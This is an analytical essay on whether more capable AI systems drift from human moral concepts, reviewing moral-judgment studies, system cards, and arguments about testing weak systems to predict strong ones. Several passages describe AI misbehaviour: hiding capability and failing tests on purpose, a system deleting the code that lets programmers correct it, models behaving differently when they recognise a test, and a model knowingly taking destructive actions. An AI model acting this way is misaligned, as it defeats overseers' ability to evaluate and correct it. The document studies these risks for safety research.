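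Better understanding can lead training to select the wrong concept. Suppose that 100 of the hospital's 12,000 labels are wrong in a predictable way, because one ward recorded its fatal overdoses as "treatment" to avoid an inquiry. Training would favour a system that predicted what the doctors write down, which would match every label, over one that applied their real concept of killing, which would disagree with those 100. A weaker system might not have noticed the pattern. If the favoured system later found a plan that would kill a patient in a way the ward would again record as treatment, it would not classify the plan as killing, even though it is killing under the doctors' real concept.

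Convergence would still make a good outcome easier to reach. A system that already has the doctors' concept might need only a few well-chosen labels to start using it, much as the CoinRun agent needed only a few relocated coins. If this happens often, larger models' verdicts should be closer to people's, and researchers can check whether they are.

### Seventy-five models and a runaway car

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, made this check with 75 language model configurations, ranging from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Some configurations are successive versions of one model, or one model with extended reasoning switched on or off. The developers of GPT and Claude don't disclose their models' sizes, so Takemoto used published estimates.

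The dilemmas follow the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions from people around the world. In each one, a self-driving car is about to crash, and the respondent chooses who dies. Takemoto generated 10,000 such scenarios, varying the age, sex, social status, fitness, species and number of the potential victims. He also varied whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally and whether the car had to swerve. Models that reasoned at length before answering judged only the first 5,000 scenarios because they took longer.

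For each of the nine factors, Takemoto calculated how much it changed the chance that a model spared a group, averaged over everything else. For example, if a model spares a group 70% of the time when its members are young and 30% of the time when they are old, the effect of youth is 0.4. Nine such numbers describe a model, and nine describe the average human respondent. With m for the model's effects and h for the human ones, the distance between them is:

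D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

A model with a distance D of zero gives every factor the same weight that people give it on average. Across the 75 configurations, distance fell as size S grew, following the power law D ∝ S^−0.10, with a standard error of 0.01 on the exponent. A tenfold increase in size therefore reduces the distance by about 21%.

| Increase in size | Share of the distance that remains |
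|---|---|
| 10 times | 79% |
| 100 times | 63% |
| 1,000 times | 50% |
| 3,700 times (the whole range tested) | 44% |

Progress is slow enough that, if the trend continued that far, a model with a trillion parameters would need about a quadrillion to halve its distance from human judgments again. Size explains only half of the variation. In Takemoto's simplest statistical model that allows for differences between model families, a typical configuration lies off the trend by about as much as a tenfold change in size would move it. Newer models were no closer to people than older ones of the same size, but nearly all the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for a trend to show.

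Models that used extended reasoning judged more like people than other models of the same size, especially when they were small. By the published coefficients, reasoning reduces the distance from human judgements by about 30% at 1 billion parameters, 20% at 10 billion and 9% at 100 billion, and the benefit disappears at around 500 billion. This is some evidence against the fear that reasoning moves a model away from human judgement, though these models reasoned only briefly about one familiar kind of dilemma and were not asked to revise their principles.

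Larger models also seemed to cluster more tightly around the trend. Takemoto, who judged this by looking at the graph, suggests that large models may be converging on a single moral profile or that each may be answering more consistently. Only the first explanation would support the convergence hypotheses, and even then the shared profile might not be the human one. A power law approaches zero distance from human judgments by construction, and Takemoto didn't compare it with a curve that levels off above zero.

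A single distance also doesn't show which factors a model and people disagree on. A model that is off by 0.13 on all nine factors has a distance of about 0.4, and so does a model that matches people on eight factors and is off by 0.4 on the ninth. The second model might give far less weight than people do to whether a victim is a human or a pet, which is the kind of error at issue here. Every option in the Moral Machine also kills somebody, so the models never had to judge whether something counts as a killing.

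### How models price lives

A model's answers could also become more orderly as it grows without becoming more like human answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two possible states of the world they would prefer. The pairs came from a set of 500 states, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models could answer only "A" or "B", and the researchers asked each question in both orders.

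They then looked for a set of utilities that would predict the choices. In their statistical model, each outcome's utility varies around a mean μ with a spread σ, and the chance that a language model picks outcome x over outcome y is:

P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Φ turns a gap into a probability, so a gap of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 84%, and 2 gives 98%. If a model answered haphazardly, no set of utilities would predict its choices well. Utilities predicted choices better in larger models, and circular preferences (preferring x to y, y to z and z to x) fell below 1% in the largest. More capable models also had utilities more similar to one another, which Mazeika and colleagues think is largely because their training text overlaps.

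Some of these shared values were disturbing. To compare how models valued lives in different countries, the researchers fitted a utility curve for each country, U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives. They then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. The results implied that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed, although they were less attracted to coercive power. So a model can become more coherent and still have values that few people would endorse.

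However, the method magnifies small differences. If a is 0.5 for two countries, a gap of 1.15 between their curves becomes an exchange rate of ten to one, because e^(1.15/0.5) is about 10. The source of the gap therefore matters, and a model that had to answer "A" or "B" had no way to indicate that the two were equal. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), researchers gave GPT-4o a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, and it consistently rated lives as equally valuable, whatever the nationality. The original preferences may therefore have been a way of breaking ties, just as a person can always take the left of two identical socks without preferring it. A tie-breaker could still matter if a system had to allocate a hospital's last ventilator, since it would have no neutral option either.

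The setting also affects the exchange rates. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to make similar choices as part of a writing task, such as a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models ranked broad kinds of outcome in roughly the same order across settings, but their exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A rate of ten lives for one in a school essay could become four for one, or 25 for one, in a Reddit post. When the models compared countries on matters such as culture and beauty with no writing task attached, all five favoured richer countries more than they did on average across settings, so the bare question didn't give a neutral average either.

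More capable models weren't more stable across settings. In the country comparisons, a change of setting significantly altered Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices in 33 of 60 tests, compared with 15 of 60 for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model. Part of this difference could be statistical, since a change is easier to detect in a model that answers more consistently. Still, the results show that coherence in one setting is poor evidence of stable values across settings.

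### Reasons and choices

Two studies compared models' reasoning about moral dilemmas with the choices they made. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), Kasat, Singh and colleagues collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six classic dilemmas, including whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife. Other language models then sorted the reasoning into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. Kohlberg thought that people progress from fear of punishment, through respect for social rules, to universal principles.

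| Kohlberg stages | Models' answers | Typical human adults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3: punishment, self-interest, others' approval | 4% | about 30% |
| 4: law and social order | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 and 6: abstract principles | 86% | about 20% |

By this measure, models don't reason much like people. Larger models tended to score even higher, which takes them further from the human norm. Takemoto, however, found that larger models were closer to people. Both results can be right, because a model can talk about universal dignity and still weigh young lives against old ones much as the average respondent does.

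The models' reasoning and choices mostly agreed, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models, notably GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, tended to give principled justifications for choices that the researchers associated with a lower stage. This mismatch was smallest in the large models trained for reasoning. Kasat and colleagues suggest that training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the substance.

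That goes further than the evidence. Kohlberg assigned stages to people's reasons, not their choices, so a person can defend stealing the drug, or refusing to, at any stage. This makes it hard to say that a choice is at a lower stage than its justification. The judging models may also have favoured certain language because of their own training, as Kasat and colleagues acknowledge. The result is still a reason not to treat an eloquent explanation as proof of the rule a model uses.

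In *Crocodile Tears*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu of Harvard presented four models with three kinds of trade-off. A "taboo" trade-off sets a sacred value against a secular one, such as worker safety against profit. A "routine" one is between two secular values, such as pay and commuting time, and a "tragic" one is between two sacred values, such as worker safety and protecting the environment. They ran each model 15 times in April 2025, asking it to rate how difficult each decision was and to choose on a sliding scale with a noncommittal midpoint.

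| Trade-off | Mean difficulty rating | Chose option 1 | No decision | Chose option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 2.30 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Routine | 4.93 | 26 | 31 | 3 |
| Tragic | 4.69 | 52 | 6 | 2 |

In an earlier study with the same dilemmas, people found the tragic trade-offs hardest and split roughly evenly between the options. The models rated these trade-offs about as hard as the routine ones, but chose the same option in 87% of trials, usually the one that dealt with an immediate danger to people. Hubbard and colleagues call this "crocodile tears", because a user who sees a model seem to struggle with a dilemma may trust that it has weighed both sides.

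The comparison may make the models look more certain than they are. A human sample contains many people who disagree with one another, whereas running one model 15 times is more like asking one person 15 times, and that person might find the question hard but still give the same answer every time. The models that committed to an answer on routine trade-offs also chose option 1 by 26 trials to 3, so the order of the options may explain some of the agreement. Still, the four models came from different developers and agreed, so most people who consult such models about a question that divides the public may get the same answer.

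### Rewording, then and now

Early evidence on model size was more alarming. In *The state of LLM ethical decision-making*, the AI company Imbue describes testing GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model of 2020, on everyday moral judgements. With the right prompts, GPT-3 did better than the average human labeller, but the researchers could easily make it fail by rewording a scenario without really changing its meaning. In many cases, larger models, up to the size of GPT-3, were more certain of the wrong answer.

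Newer models are far more capable, but irrelevant changes still affect their moral verdicts. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) gave recent models 847 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese test. In nine models, they separately varied the language of the story and that of the model's written reasoning. Changing the story's language shifted the share of people the model blamed by 3.5 percentage points on average, while changing the reasoning language shifted it by 7.2. One model condemned wealthy parents for demanding a paternity test when it judged the story in English, but supported them when it judged the story in Chinese.

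Recent models also judged more leniently than people. Forum users blamed the person telling the story in 53.6% of the Reddit cases, while 13 models did so in 39.6% on average. For the Chinese dilemmas, the figures were 50% and 29.7%. These tests show that a model can judge car crashes much as people do and still differ from them on family quarrels. However, the forum's users aren't a representative sample. The tests also don't repeat the GPT-3 rewordings, so they can't show whether those errors have gone away.

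### What a human yardstick can measure

In Takemoto's results, larger models' moral judgements were on average closer to people's, over a 3,700-fold range of sizes. This counts against the crude worry that capability by itself drives moral judgement away from people's. But larger models could also have had better safety training, which may explain much of the trend and would be hard to separate from size.

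But a model that judges more like people doesn't always judge better. In the original Moral Machine experiment, respondents on average preferred to spare people of high social status. Suppose the effect of status on their choices was 0.3. Ignoring status would add 0.3² to a model's squared distance from the respondents, while sharing their prejudice would add nothing. The prejudiced model would therefore score as better aligned on Takemoto's measure. Takemoto acknowledges that the measure compares models with an average of mostly Western respondents, not with a universal moral standard. When Mazeika and colleagues call GPT-4o's unequal valuation of lives morally concerning, they apply the standard that lives count equally, which doesn't depend on survey answers.

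The problem gets worse if models come to judge better than people do. If the distance falls for years and then starts to rise, the newest model may have found a mistake in common moral opinion, as early opponents of slavery did, or it may have adopted something like the heartbeat rule. Researchers couldn't tell which from the distance alone. They would have to look at the cases where the model and people disagree, and at the reasons on each side.

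A model's answers to dilemmas also predict its conduct poorly. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) elicited preferences from seven models, much as Mazeika and colleagues had done, and found them highly coherent. A model's fitted utilities predicted about 94% of the choices held back from the fitting. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and told them that if their work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The outcome was sometimes one the model had ranked highly, such as saving lives in a favoured country, and sometimes one it had ranked low. Language models judging the work blind preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

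The models could have done better work, since telling them directly to make an effort produced the preferred version 76.8% of the time. When the prize would fund something plainly harmful, judges preferred the models' work to work done with no cause attached only 40.5% of the time, even after the researchers had removed outright refusals. So a moral distinction did affect the models' work, but developers had probably trained it into them. The rankings the models gave in the choice test had no detectable effect on their work.

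## What tests on a weaker system can show about a stronger one

Until a stronger system exists, developers can test only the current one, but they can do so before giving it more power. The hospital could try its system on thousands of cases in a closed setting and connect it to the wards only if it got them all right. How much protection this gives depends on what changes between the last test and the first real decision, though many engineers would regard such testing as the obvious answer to the whole problem.

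### Danaher, Bostrom and Yudkowsky

Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015) sets out this answer on behalf of the critics of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Testers keep the system in a "box", a simulated environment that recreates real situations, and watch it over many trials. If it keeps behaving well, they infer that it is benevolent and let it out. Arbital calls this the safety test objection.

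Bostrom had already replied that a hostile system might work out what the testers wanted to see and behave well until nobody could stop it. He called this the treacherous turn. The system might also fail some of the harder tests on purpose to hide how capable it had become.

Danaher, a law lecturer who also writes philosophy, thought this reply had a troubling consequence: if safe and dangerous systems both behave well in the box, no amount of good behaviour could show that a system is safe. He compared Bostrom to "sceptical theists", who defend belief in God against the argument from pointless suffering. When a deer burns to death in a forest fire that nobody sees, they say that people know too little to conclude that its suffering serves no purpose. Their critics answer that someone who believed this would not know whether to rescue a dying child, since the child's suffering might serve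 a purpose too.

Danaher saw two ways to take the comparison. Bostrom's reply might be absurd, because by the same reasoning we should suspect that a self-driving car, or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, is already hiding its intelligence. Or Bostrom might be right, and people should be more frightened than Bostrom is and shut down AI research altogether. Danaher didn't choose between them, but asked how likely a scenario has to be before it deserves this much weight.

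Yudkowsky answers on Arbital that evidence is useless only when it is equally likely under both hypotheses. In his example, a stranger is due to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal that would let a con man steal ten billion from you. Asking him for five-dollar bills all day Tuesday can't reassure you, because an altruist and a con man would both hand them over. If you thought on Monday that there was a 1% chance he was a con man, you should still think so after he has given you a hundred five-dollar bills.

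The evidence has to come from another source. Yudkowsky suggests keeping a permanent log of the system's reasoning, started early enough to record its first thought of hiding anything. Bostrom doubted that this would work for long against a clever enough system. Yudkowsky also rejects the comparison with theism, because a con man has an obvious reason to seem friendly, whereas it is hard to see why a benevolent God would want malaria.

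Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about deception, but divergence is much easier to detect in an honest system. If the hospital asks an honest system with the heartbeat rule about the brain poison, it will answer "harm". A system with the doctors' concept of killing would answer differently, so one question is enough to distinguish them. Ten thousand questions about ordinary overdoses would not help, because both systems would answer them the same way. The five-dollar bills are uninformative for the same reason, although here nobody is running a con. Danaher's fear that evidence is useless therefore doesn't apply to divergence in an honest system, provided that somebody thinks of the right question.

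### Draws from two barrels

Arbital compares testing a weak system to drawing balls from barrel A, and the strong system's decisions to drawing balls from barrel B. If you draw at random from A and every ball is white, you can use statistics to estimate how many black balls A is likely to contain. You can't infer anything about B unless you have some reason to think the two barrels are alike.

Any prediction could be doubted this way. An electron's mass before 1 January 2017 and its mass afterwards could count as two barrels, yet nobody expects them to differ. The Arbital entry accepts this and says that the doubt needs a substantive reason. It offers several reasons in the case of AI, and the simplest is that a more capable system chooses from more options.

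The entry states the condition semi-formally. As before, the system maximises U, while V measures true value to people, with zero for never having run the system. Call the plans that the weak system can find Π₁, and the larger set that the strong system can find Π₂. Let π₁ be the plan in Π₁ with the highest expected U, and π₂ the plan in Π₂ with the highest expected U. The dangerous case is the one where

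E[V | π₁] > 0 and E[V | π₂] < 0

One unchanged goal then gives a good result when the options are few and a bad one when they are many. Some invented numbers show how little it takes. Suppose the hospital rebuilds its system three times, and each version can find one more plan than the last:

| Plan | First version able to find it | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard operation | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Improved operation | 2 | 4 | 4 |
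| Better drug | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Drug that destroys the brain, with the patient's organs going to others | 4 | 9 | −50 |

For the first three versions, U and V agree exactly, so every test gives a perfect result. The system's measure is wrong about only one plan in the table, but version 4 can find that plan and will choose it every time.

People who expect alignment to be difficult think a disaster after a clean record should hardly surprise anyone. They rate the justified surprise at about 1 on Arbital's scale, where 10 is the greatest shock. That rating is an opinion, not a measurement. The condition shows that disaster can follow a clean record, but not how often it does.

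### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a hospital tests its AI system on 3,000 cases drawn at random from those the system will face, and the system gets them all right. If it fails on a proportion p of such cases, the chance of a perfect record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which equals 0.05 when p is about 0.1%. With any higher failure rate, a perfect record would occur less than 5% of the time, so the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%.

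That bound may still be too high, because a system that vets a million care plans a year could get almost a thousand of them wrong and stay within it. To lower the bound to one in a million, the hospital would need about three million clean tests.

The bound also assumes that later cases come in the same mix as the tests. If the mix changes, but no kind of case becomes more than 50 times as common as in testing, the bound weakens from 0.1% to 5%. This is because the overall failure rate is the sum, over all kinds of case, of each kind's share of cases times the system's failure rate on that kind, and no term in that sum can grow by more than a factor of 50.

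Suppose, as a worst case, that disputes about sedating dying patients make up one test case in a thousand and the system misjudges all of them. Its true failure rate in testing is then 0.1%, and there is about a 5% chance that 3,000 random tests include no such dispute. If the hospital then opens a hospice and these disputes become one case in twenty, the system will get 5% of its cases wrong.

| How later cases differ from the tests | What 3,000 clean tests establish, with 95% confidence |
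|---|---|
| Same mix | Less than 0.1% fail |
| No kind is more than 50 times as common | At most 5% fail |
| Some kinds are 1,000 times as common | Practically nothing |
| Some kinds never appeared in testing | Nothing about those kinds |

Goodhart's curse can easily put a strong planner in the lower half of this table. If the brain-destroying drug is one plan in ten million but has the highest score, the planner will pick it every time, making the bad case ten million times as frequent.

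The hospital can do better than random sampling by choosing its test cases deliberately. If its staff suspect that sedation will cause trouble, they can write 3,000 cases about sedation and get a bound of 0.1% for that topic alone. This helps only with topics they have thought of.

### When the rule in use is no longer the rule tested

The statistics so far concern a fixed system. Its verdict on a case depends on a description D of the case and a rule R applied to that description. The hospital tested R₀(D₀(case)), and the rebuilt system computes R₁(D₁(case)). If either the rule or the descriptions have changed, the bound no longer applies, even to cases identical to the tests. The 3,000 results are evidence about the rebuilt system only to the extent that there is reason to think the two functions agree.

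In an example from Arbital, programmers install a block of code that detects a certain class of bad thought, suspends the system and alerts them so that they can correct its goals. The code works in every test. A more advanced version of the system later examines its own code, realises that this block can only make it worse at achieving its current goals, and deletes it. The tests correctly showed that the block worked, but they couldn't show whether a more advanced version would keep it.

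Extra tests on the old system don't help with this kind of risk. Suppose the hospital guesses there is a one in twenty chance that rebuilding changed the rule for some important kind of case. Running three million tests on the old system instead of 3,000 could lower the hospital's bound from 0.1% to 0.0001%, but the chance that rebuilding changed the rule would still be one in twenty.

Rerunning the 3,000 cases on the new system gives a new bound. The result can mislead if the test cases have leaked into the new system's training data, because the system may remember the answers. The bound also no longer applies once the system changes again. A model that stays the same between releases can go a long time between tests, but one that revises its principles while it works could change its verdicts soon after passing a test.

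### Cases that people cannot judge

Testers also need to know the right answers. Once the hospital's system understands physiology better than the doctors do, it will propose plans that nobody on the staff can label correctly.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study a general version of this problem: how to train a system to report what it believes about things its developers can't observe. In one of their examples, developers train a program to judge whether computer code is correct, using a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the program could have learned either to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would conclude about it. These two policies give different answers only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, so the engineer's labels can't show which one the program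 has learned.

They prove a general result about situations like this. They call two goals ambiguous if the same behaviour is best for both in every situation available for training. If a training method doesn't favour any one of the systems that perform perfectly in those situations, it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal everywhere else. For a system that answers questions, the wrong goal is to simulate the people who grade it. Friedl and colleagues show that training may produce such a simulator even if the graders never make a mistake during training, provided they would make one in some situation outside it.

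Another of their theorems shows that if the graders make mistakes in training, and the mistakes follow a pattern that a system can learn, every system that performs perfectly is a simulator of the graders. The invented ward that recorded its fatal overdoses as treatment is an example.

The first result makes the old counting argument precise. It shows that training may go wrong, but it doesn't show how likely that is. It also applies only to training methods that don't favour one perfect performer over another. Real methods have an inductive bias, and if that bias reliably favoured honest answers, the theorem wouldn't apply to them. In another respect the result is too optimistic, because Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same set of variables. A system that had redescribed patients as patterns of information would break that assumption,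 and Friedl and colleagues suggest that it may then be hard even to define an honest answer.

More encouragingly, they also prove that in suitable environments, a system that is capable enough and has enough information to work out the answer is honest if and only if its answers are true. So wherever people can check the answers, rewarding true ones also rewards honesty.

The things people can check also change. Astronomers inferred that Neptune existed from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Galle saw it through a telescope. Similarly, the hospital may buy a scanner that shows what a new drug does to the brain, or it may wait and see which patients wake up. These checks can settle questions of fact (though sometimes too late for the patient), but not a moral disagreement like the one over Terri Schiavo.

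LaCroix and Luccioni argue in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025) that such disagreements make it impossible to build a test of whether a system is ethical. A benchmark is a set of cases and a way of scoring the answers, which requires a ground truth. Moral dilemmas make poor test cases because philosophers design them to have no agreed answer. Surveys like the Moral Machine show what people say they would want, which is at best a substitute for what is right. Philosophers also disagree about whether there are any moral facts for a benchmark to measure.

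This is a good objection to a company's claim that its car is more ethical than a rival's because it scored higher on a survey. It is a weaker objection to asking whether a system has kept to the intended classification. Whatever the truth about moral facts, the hospital's doctors meant something by "killing", and people can ask them what it was. LaCroix and Luccioni themselves recommend that researchers talk about values instead of ethics and say whose values they mean.

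Labels are often wrong even on simple matters. Some of the most widely used datasets in AI have an average labelling error rate of 3.3%. At that rate, 3,000 test cases would include about 99 wrong labels. A system that matched every label would have reproduced all of those mistakes, so a perfect score should cause more concern than a slightly lower one.

LaCroix and Luccioni think that even if moral facts exist, rare cases would make any benchmark inadequate. A chess program that meets an unfamiliar position will at worst lose a game, but a system that acts in the world can do serious damage the first time it meets an unfamiliar case. Rare cases don't seem to justify the word "impossible", though, because a benchmark can still bound the failure rate for the kinds of case it includes.

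### When a system recognises the test

A system that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the two, even without a plan to deceive anyone, just as a learner may drive more carefully with an examiner in the car. If it does, the testers aren't sampling its behavior in real use, even if the test cases are perfect copies of real ones.

Developers now look for signs that a model recognises when it is being tested, and report the results in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model said it was in a test significantly more often than earlier models had. In its card for Claude Mythos 5, published the same month, Anthropic added that the model doesn't always put this awareness into words. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's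 November card as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and scored about the same on most alignment evaluations. These scores alone can't show whether the newer model behaves as well as the old one, or behaves worse outside tests and scores well because it recognises them more often.

### If capability grows in steps

Tests on a weaker system look much more useful if engineers don't have to go straight from a weak system to an overwhelmingly powerful one. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue this in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares say the central difficulty is a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to resist correction, and "after", when it could kill everyone. They argue that engineers can test their ideas only before the gap,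 and that the ideas have to work after it on the first attempt.

Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a long continuum between the two. Microsoft, for example, is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool, but couldn't take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can observe problems and fix them, as happened with cars and planes. They point out that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, which they credit to a cycle of releasing models, noticing problems and patching them.

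Barnett and colleagues also revive Danaher's complaint, arguing that a theory is unfalsifiable if it makes predictions only about future superintelligences and none about the systems people can study now. Homemade cookies that a colleague brings to the office could likewise be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. Barnett and colleagues run an AI company that aims to automate all valuable work, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but their demand for testable predictions is fair. The worry about moral categories can meet part of that demand, because it implies that as models become more capable, some of their moral verdicts will change in ways their designers would reject. Anyone with access to several generations of models can look for such changes.

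If each model is only a little more capable than the last, developers can test every one and extrapolate the trend. This works well under three conditions, the first of which is that the results change smoothly. They don't in the table of hospital plans. The value of the chosen plan rises from 3 to 4 to 5 over the first three versions, so extending the trend would give 6 for the fourth, but the actual value is −50. Each version had only one more plan available than the last, and the goal never changed, but a system that always takes the highest-scoring plan can switch abruptly to a very different one.

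Many problems, though, would show up in a mild form before they became lethal. Before a system can design a drug that destroys the brain and spares the heart, it might well propose one that leaves patients permanently confused and classify the result too leniently. Doctors who noticed this could find the fault while it was still small. The argument from gradual growth is strongest for faults of this kind.

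The steps between models also have to stay small compared with the changes that matter. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz discusses Anthropic's tests of whether its models could help people make biological weapons. Each new model does modestly better than the last, and Anthropic judges whether it has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz expects a step change at some point and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". He also cites an estimate by METR, which measures what AI systems can do, that AI has made AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. If that continues, developers may have less time to study each model before the next one arrives.

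Small changes can also add up to a large one. Barnett and colleagues argue that training reliably instils values, and give the example that someone raised in a culture that regards lending money at interest as immoral will predictably come to share this view. That is probably right for a single generation, but over the centuries that Christian Europe taught this view, "usury" changed its meaning from any interest at all to excessive interest. Most people along the way presumably learned roughly what their elders taught them. Comparing each generation with the one before might have shown almost no change, even though an ordinary loan at interest had moved from one moral category to another between the first generation and the last.

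Finally, correction has to remain possible. A gradual progression from weak to overwhelming systems gives developers many chances to find a fault, but after the last chance, the next system has to work without another. That system may at least be only slightly more capable than the one before it. Developers must also be willing to act on what they find, even though a test that rejects a bad system doesn't give them a good one to use instead. Arbital compares relying on safety tests to generating random code and keeping whatever happens to sort a list correctly. Almost nothing passes, and after enough frustration somebody lowers the standard.

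### What developers compare from one model to the next

Developers already do much of this step-by-step testing. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), the company uses fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. It tracks the fixed tests across generations of models and considers the scores useful for comparing them, even though models can sometimes recognise a test. The categories it lists don't include a set of moral cases.

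Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 compares the model with its predecessor, Opus 5. Over long conversations, Opus 5.5 handled requests about biological weapons better, but requests about tracking and surveillance and about influence operations worse. It gave harmless answers to single requests slightly less often, mainly because of questions about illegal drugs. Its results on child safety and mental health were about the same. So comparing generations does reveal changes, and a newer, more capable model can get worse in one area while improving in another.

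The cards don't show alignment steadily declining as capability rises. In July, Anthropic described Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on an automated behavioural audit, with particularly high scores for following the company's constitution, which sets out the values it wants its models to have. Sonnet 5, a less capable model, did better than the previous Sonnet but worse than more capable recent models. Mythos 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 and slightly below an earlier preview of Mythos. As with Takemoto's results, safety training may explain much of the pattern.

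These comparisons have several weaknesses as evidence of whether a moral category has moved. One is that the baseline can change from one comparison to the next, which makes it impossible to read a trend from the results. Mowshowitz complains in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's safety report compares its new model sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that the new model always wins.

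A total score can stay the same while individual verdicts change. Suppose two models each get 98% of 3,000 moral cases right. They may have failed on the same 60 cases, or the newer model may have corrected all 60 old errors and made 60 new ones. In the second case, the models would disagree on 120 cases despite having the same score. Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5.5 with Opus 5 reports results by area, but doesn't list the cases on which the verdict changed, which readers would need to see reclassification directly.

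A model's behaviour can also change while its moral categories stay the same. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and its analysis of the model's internal workings indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. The model apparently categorised the actions correctly but took them anyway. A behavioural test would have given the same result if the model had stopped regarding such actions as wrong.

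Lastly, the graders may change along with the models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique from June 2026, points out that the AI evaluators Anthropic used came largely from the same family as the model they were judging, so their agreement might reflect shared assumptions. The critique doesn't claim that this made Opus 4.8 unsafe. But suppose the hospital's AI grader were built on the same new model as its rebuilt system, and both now classified patients as patterns of information. The system would treat a lethal injection as the loss of one copy, and the grader would mark that answer correct.

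## Ways to predict, detect or limit divergence

If tests on a weaker system can miss a change in its moral categories, developers need other ways to predict the change or limit the damage. There are several, but researchers have tried most of them only on small models, and each helps more with some of the three routes than with others.

### Predicting the side effects of training

Developers train a model towards an alignment target, which is a document or list of values such as Anthropic's constitution. Training on one of those values can change how the model treats the others. For example, *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) cites research in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. In that paper, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues set out to measure such side effects on a large scale and to predict them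 before training.

They took 66 values from the constitution and trained a separate copy of a model on each of 49 of them. They did this with four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and with two training methods. One method trained the model to prefer whichever of two replies followed the value better, and the other trained it to imitate good replies. They then tested the copies on 11,188 scenarios in which two values support different actions.

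Let a be a score between 0 and 1 for how far the original model's actions support some value, and a′ the score after training on another value. The effect of the training is:

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises, and G = (a′ − a) / a if it falls

If training a model to be kind raises its honesty score from 0.6 to 0.8, the score has moved halfway to a perfect 1, so G is 0.5. If the score drops from 0.6 to 0.3, it has fallen by half, so G is −0.5. Calculating G for every pair of trained and tested values gives a matrix with 49 rows and 66 columns.

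A network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, predict this matrix much better than descriptions of the values do. Liu and colleagues recorded activations for replies that followed a value and for replies that opposed it. The difference gives each value a direction, and values with similar directions should affect each other. The best methods based on activations reached a correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ranking. Comparing descriptions, on the assumption that training on one value strengthens others with similar descriptions, gave a correlation of 0.05.

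If similarities and effects both followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.45 would let a developer pick the larger of two side effects about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This could help decide which side effects to test first, but it is far too weak to replace the tests. No method based on similarity could have reached a correlation above about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while side effects differ slightly.

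Developers could also use the directions to check a whole alignment target for coherence. Liu and colleagues trained a model on each of 64 different sets of six values. They inserted into each model's conversations a reply that broke its values, as though the model had given it. Models were more likely to return to their values if the directions for their six values were closer together, with a correlation of 0.43.

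The study varied what the models learned rather than how capable they were. It still gives a little evidence about capability, because the pattern of similarities was much the same in all the models (average correlation 0.84), even though the larger ones had about four times as many parameters as the smaller ones. But two models could both represent honesty as similar to fairness and still disagree about whether a misleading half-truth is honest.

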